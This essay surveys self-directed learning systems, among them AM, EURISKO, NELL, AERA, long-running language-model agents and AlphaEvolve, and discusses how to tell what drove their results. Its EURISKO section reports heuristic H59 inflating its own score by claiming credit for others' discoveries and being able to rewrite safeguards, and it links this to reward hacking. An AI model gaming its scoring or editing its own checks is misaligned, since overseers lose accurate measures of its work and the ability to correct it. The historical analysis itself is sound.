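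These results came from runs without human guidance, each taking an hour or two of computing time, but a person had to develop AM's best ideas further by hand. Lenat counted two moments of great insight and about twenty times as many moments of "stupid misdirection". For instance, AM repeatedly combined the operation of combining functions with itself, until a heuristic against repetitive behaviour stopped most such loops.

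AM slowed down because its heuristics suited the concepts it started with, and it had no way to make the new heuristics it needed as it moved from sets to numbers. Lenat expected that without any heuristics, AM "would just sit there", because it would have nothing plausible to do. AM's goal and its means of learning were both in the same set of hand-written rules.

Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, partly rebuilt AM and found another reason for the slowdown. One heuristic took AM from collections to numbers by replacing every item in a collection with the symbol T, so any collection of five items became T T T T T. Lenat named these new collections "Numbers", but Haase argued that the program had not made that connection itself. In AM they were just a special kind of collection. They had no internal structure for the same heuristic to work on, so the heuristic never produced anything again.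 Haase concluded that discovery can continue only if a program can use its new concepts to make more.

### EURISKO and the heuristic that took the credit

The obvious remedy was to have a program discover heuristics the way AM had discovered concepts. Lenat reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that this took about six years, because the first attempts almost always produced useless rules.

The failures led Lenat to a new explanation of why AM had worked. AM defined each concept by a short program in the language Lisp, and made new concepts by altering these programs. For example, replacing "set" with "list" turns a program that recognises sets of sets into one that recognises lists of lists. Lisp is so close to mathematics that small changes to short programs often gave meaningful concepts. As AM built on its own discoveries, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and random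 changes produced more nonsense.

Heuristics were even harder to alter because many had parts more than a page long. Lenat split these parts into many smaller slots, which reduced the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and useful new heuristics began to appear. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown made the choice of representation central to their account of both programs and asked where the meaning of AM's discoveries lay. The language a learner uses to write its ideas makes some of them short and easy to find, much as AIXI's prior gives more weight to worlds that a short program can describe. For AM, that help came from the designers of Lisp, and Lenat didn't notice it at first.

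EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat typed in 146 concepts describing the rules and supplied a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated a battle and turned the differences between winner and loser into design rules. It ended up with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. This fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers then changed the rules, and a new EURISKO fleet won again in 1982.

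The work took 1,300 hours of computing time, but about every 12 hours Lenat went through the results, removed heuristics that seemed wrong and rewarded the good ones. He gave the human 60% of the credit for the victory and the program 40%, and thought that neither could have won without the other.

Many of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes in the tournament rules. Under the 1981 rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. These discoveries served the goal of winning the tournament very well, but Lenat accepted that few of them would apply to real ships.

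EURISKO also found loopholes in its own scoring, decades before the experiments on reward hacking in language models. Each heuristic had a worth of up to 1,000, which rose when it contributed to valuable discoveries. H59, one of the first heuristics the program created, soon reached 999. Lenat monitored it and found that it waited until another part of the program made a promising conjecture, then added its own name to the list of discoverers. This behavior was hard to prevent because heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard. Lenat finally put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not change it.

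Another new heuristic was to delete every heuristic that EURISKO had made. The program happened to delete that one early, before it could do much damage.

Results in other fields were mixed. EURISKO helped find new designs for three-dimensional computer chips, where about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting. In elementary mathematics, it ran for about 500 hours and produced 200 concepts that people agreed were interesting, but no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. The program's most general methods, such as generating and testing possibilities, rarely produced anything useful. Lenat found that writing a specific heuristic for each new situation was usually more efficient. EURISKO never ran unsupervised for long, because Lenat expected its performance to level off quickly.

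### NELL reads the web

NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, began reading web pages at Carnegie Mellon University in January 2010. Its designers gave it the permanent tasks of extracting more facts each day and learning to read better than the day before. Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010) described its first 67 days in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*.

The seed contained 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which team plays which sport. Each category and relation had 10 to 15 examples. NELL also started with 500 million web pages, rules about which categories exclude each other, and four learning components. One component looked for patterns in sentences. It might learn the phrase "mayor of X" from known cities, use it to find more cities, and then learn more phrases from those.

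If c accepted patterns supported a fact, this component gave it a confidence of

1 − 0.5ᶜ

so one pattern gave 50% and four gave about 94%. NELL accepted a fact if one component was more than 90% confident or if several components proposed it. The formula works best if the patterns make unrelated mistakes, because four patterns that share a mistake provide much less evidence than the formula assumes.

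NELL accepted 242,453 beliefs in 67 days. Carlson and colleagues had people check 100 beliefs from each third of the run. The last column below shows the error rates in these samples multiplied by the number of beliefs.

| Rounds of learning | Beliefs added | Estimated share correct | Implied number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | about 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | about 22,600 |
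| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | about 32,700 |

NELL was still adding beliefs at nearly the same rate, but a growing share of them were wrong. Early mistakes became training examples for later rounds, and this version never withdrew a belief it had accepted. People spent only a few minutes after every ten rounds filtering the inference rules NELL had learned. Carlson and colleagues planned to allow 10 to 15 minutes of human help each day to keep it on track.

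Later versions of NELL could remove beliefs. By July 2017, the system had completed 1,064 rounds and held about 117 million beliefs, only 3.81 million of them with high confidence. Most were candidates, so the total is not directly comparable with the 242,453 beliefs of 2010.

Over the first 802 rounds, people sent NELL 85,088 corrections, or about 1,467 a month. Project members made most of the corrections from the first two years, and visitors to the project's website made most of the later ones. The team also introduced harder kinds of learning task as NELL became ready for them. NELL could propose new relations between its existing categories, such as which rivers flow through which cities, but a person screened the proposals before the system added 62 of them.

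NELL learned to read better over time. Its developers took the beliefs it had held at 12 points between 2010 and 2016, retrained it on each set, and had people judge its most confident new predictions, excluding any on which people had already given NELL feedback. Accuracy rose over the years. This is good evidence that earlier knowledge helped later learning, but that knowledge included the effects of thousands of corrections, so NELL did not improve entirely on its own.

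Some of NELL's errors persisted. It correctly learned that "quarterback" is a position in a sports team, but it also came to accept phrases ending in "layer", such as "cloud layer", as positions. It could not easily detect the mistake because it could check only whether its beliefs agreed with one another and with what it read, and mistaken beliefs can also agree with one another.

Progress also became harder because NELL found the common facts first. It started its list of emotions with words such as "gladness" and "loneliness", and later had to look for rarer ones such as "nonopprobriousness". It found most of the world's countries within a few hundred rounds and then kept searching for more, even when a whole year produced nothing useful. A reward for learning progress would have given NELL a reason to move on, but its goal was fixed and it could barely monitor its own performance.

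### Growing a system from a seed

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) described AERA, a program designed to change far more of itself than NELL could. The program keeps adding and deleting parts of itself as it runs. AERA starts from a seed that includes top-level goals (called drives), constraints and a little initial knowledge. It builds small models from its observations to predict what will happen next, and discards those that perform badly. It simultaneously learns, plans and decides what to attend to.

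Three things limit this freedom. The mission sets what the system must achieve and which constraints it must respect. The system also has limited time, memory and computing power. Finally, it can never rewrite some of its parts, including the code that manages its motivations, because changing that code could let it escape its constraints. Nivel and colleagues thus ruled out in advance the kind of change that let H59 inflate its own score, although a system can still find bad ways to pursue a goal it cannot change.

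Nivel and colleagues' prototype watched two people hold mock television interviews about recycling, in which they spoke and pointed at objects such as cans and bottles. From this it learned to take part in such interviews, with a vocabulary of about 100 words. Nobody gave it a grammar, but its seed contained the general goals of an interviewer and an interviewee and a short list of the kinds of things they would discuss. Nivel and colleagues also allowed such systems to use ready-made components for tasks like recognising speech.

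The people in the interviews did not have to reward or correct the system, so this is a good example of learning by observation. But the interviews were all one kind of conversation on one subject, so they provide little evidence about how much the same seed could learn in other fields.

Thórisson's two conditions are that the seed includes observable variables and that new phenomena overlap somewhat with known ones. A robot that can observe position and force illustrates both. It can learn to open doors, then use what it knows about handles and pulling to learn about drawers. It could not start learning about radio waves, however, unless somebody gave it an instrument that turned them into movements of a needle.

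These conditions specify which subjects a system can reach, but not how far or how fast it will get. AM made new concepts by changing or combining old ones, so the new always overlapped with the old, yet it still stalled. This shows that overlap alone does not keep learning going. AM is not a strict counterexample to Thórisson's hypothesis, because the hypothesis concerns systems that organise their knowledge around causes and can examine and revise small pieces of it.

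### Language-model agents on long runs

A language model starts with far more knowledge than any of these seeds contained, so it can start on an unfamiliar goal immediately. Keeping what it learns is harder, because its weights normally stay fixed while it works.

In April 2025, Sage started AI Village, in which several language models each had a computer and shared a group chat. The organisers chose the goals, first asking the agents to pick a charity and raise as much money as they could for it. Four agents raised about $2,000 in about 30 days, working a few hours a day. Viewers may have helped, since they could talk to the agents in the chat. The agents kept notes to carry information between sessions.

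Games make progress easier to measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the game Pokémon Blue after 813 hours, according to Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025). An independent developer had built the software that connected the model to the game, and changed it during the run. With the improved software, a second run took about 406 hours. The model had learned nothing from the first run, so the improvement more likely came from the developer's changes than from the model's experience, although two runs are too few to rule out luck.

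The same report describes two problems with memory. When the text the model was working from grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, it tended to repeat past actions instead of making new plans. It also spent time looking for an item that exists only in later remakes of the game. Knowledge from pretraining had helped it start, but here that knowledge was wrong for the version it was playing. Once a mistaken goal was in its notes, the model could take a long time to abandon it.

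### Agents with no task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), Stefan Szeider ran six models three times each, with no assigned task and a memory that lasted through the run. Some agents organised projects for themselves, some studied their own thinking, and others wrote philosophical reflections on their own nature. Several models did the same kind of thing in all three runs.

Anthropic reported a narrower pattern in 2025, when it let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other without giving them a subject. The conversations usually turned to consciousness, then to gratitude and spiritual themes, and sometimes ended in near silence. Neither experiment tested whether the models knew more or could do more afterwards.

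Pretraining had given these models habits that kept them active even when nobody set a goal, whereas AM would have done nothing without its heuristics. But activity is weak evidence of learning, and runs of the same model were similar, which suggests that its training largely determined what it did.

### Automated research

Research is a more demanding test because the results can be new to everyone. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose changes to computer programs, tests the results automatically and keeps the successful programs to build on for the rest of a run. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. People chose each problem and wrote the program that scored the answers.

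The method resembles EURISKO's cycle of changing a design, testing it and keeping what works. EURISKO's changes made sense only when the code was broken into very small pieces. A language model trained on a great deal of code can suggest sensible changes to much longer programs, which may be why the same cycle now achieves more.

Research inside AI companies has since become much more automated. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervised the work, and the estimate used ratings by Anthropic's own models. It also doesn't measure how much Claude learned from the work. A company's code and documents can preserve discoveries between sessions, and people can use them to build the next model, but then the learner is the company and its models together.

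### Comparisons that separate the causes

Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success because its behaviour was interesting and new, but a failure in method because nobody did follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. A case report can prove that something is possible. But if a system with a rich seed, a good simulator and an attentive designer makes discoveries, the report can't show which of the three was responsible, or whether the goal mattered.

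Lenat did compare different versions of AM. Removing the single concept of equality prevented AM from discovering numbers. Giving all its concepts the same initial worth made its performance noticeably worse but didn't stop AM. In another test, Lenat added basic concepts from geometry but no new heuristics, and AM arrived at the ideas of congruent and similar triangles. These tests are better evidence about generality than AM's list of discoveries, because they show that some heuristics worked outside the field AM was built for.

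One of EURISKO's experiments simulated animals that competed and reproduced with changes. The animals hardly improved when the changes were random, but improved quickly when heuristics guided the changes. Both versions aimed to produce fitter animals, so the difference came from the knowledge used to pursue that aim. By contrast, Lenat based his advice about which subjects suit automated discovery on looking back at the program's successes and failures. He admitted that using this advice to explain those same results was circular, and that only new subjects could test it.

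No comparable test has measured Lenat's contribution to EURISKO's victory. He could have run one copy for the same 1,300 hours without his culling, and another in which someone deleted heuristics at random. For NELL, the useful comparison would have been a copy that received no corrections. A language-model agent needs at least two comparisons. Running the same model with its notes erased between sessions would measure what it gained from experience, and running it with its notes but a different goal would show whether the goal affected what it learned.

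Such experiments are expensive when one run lasts for months, which is partly why case reports are common. They would also need several copies of each version, because a single agent can lose weeks to one wrong note, and one run is not enough to tell whether that was bad luck or typical.
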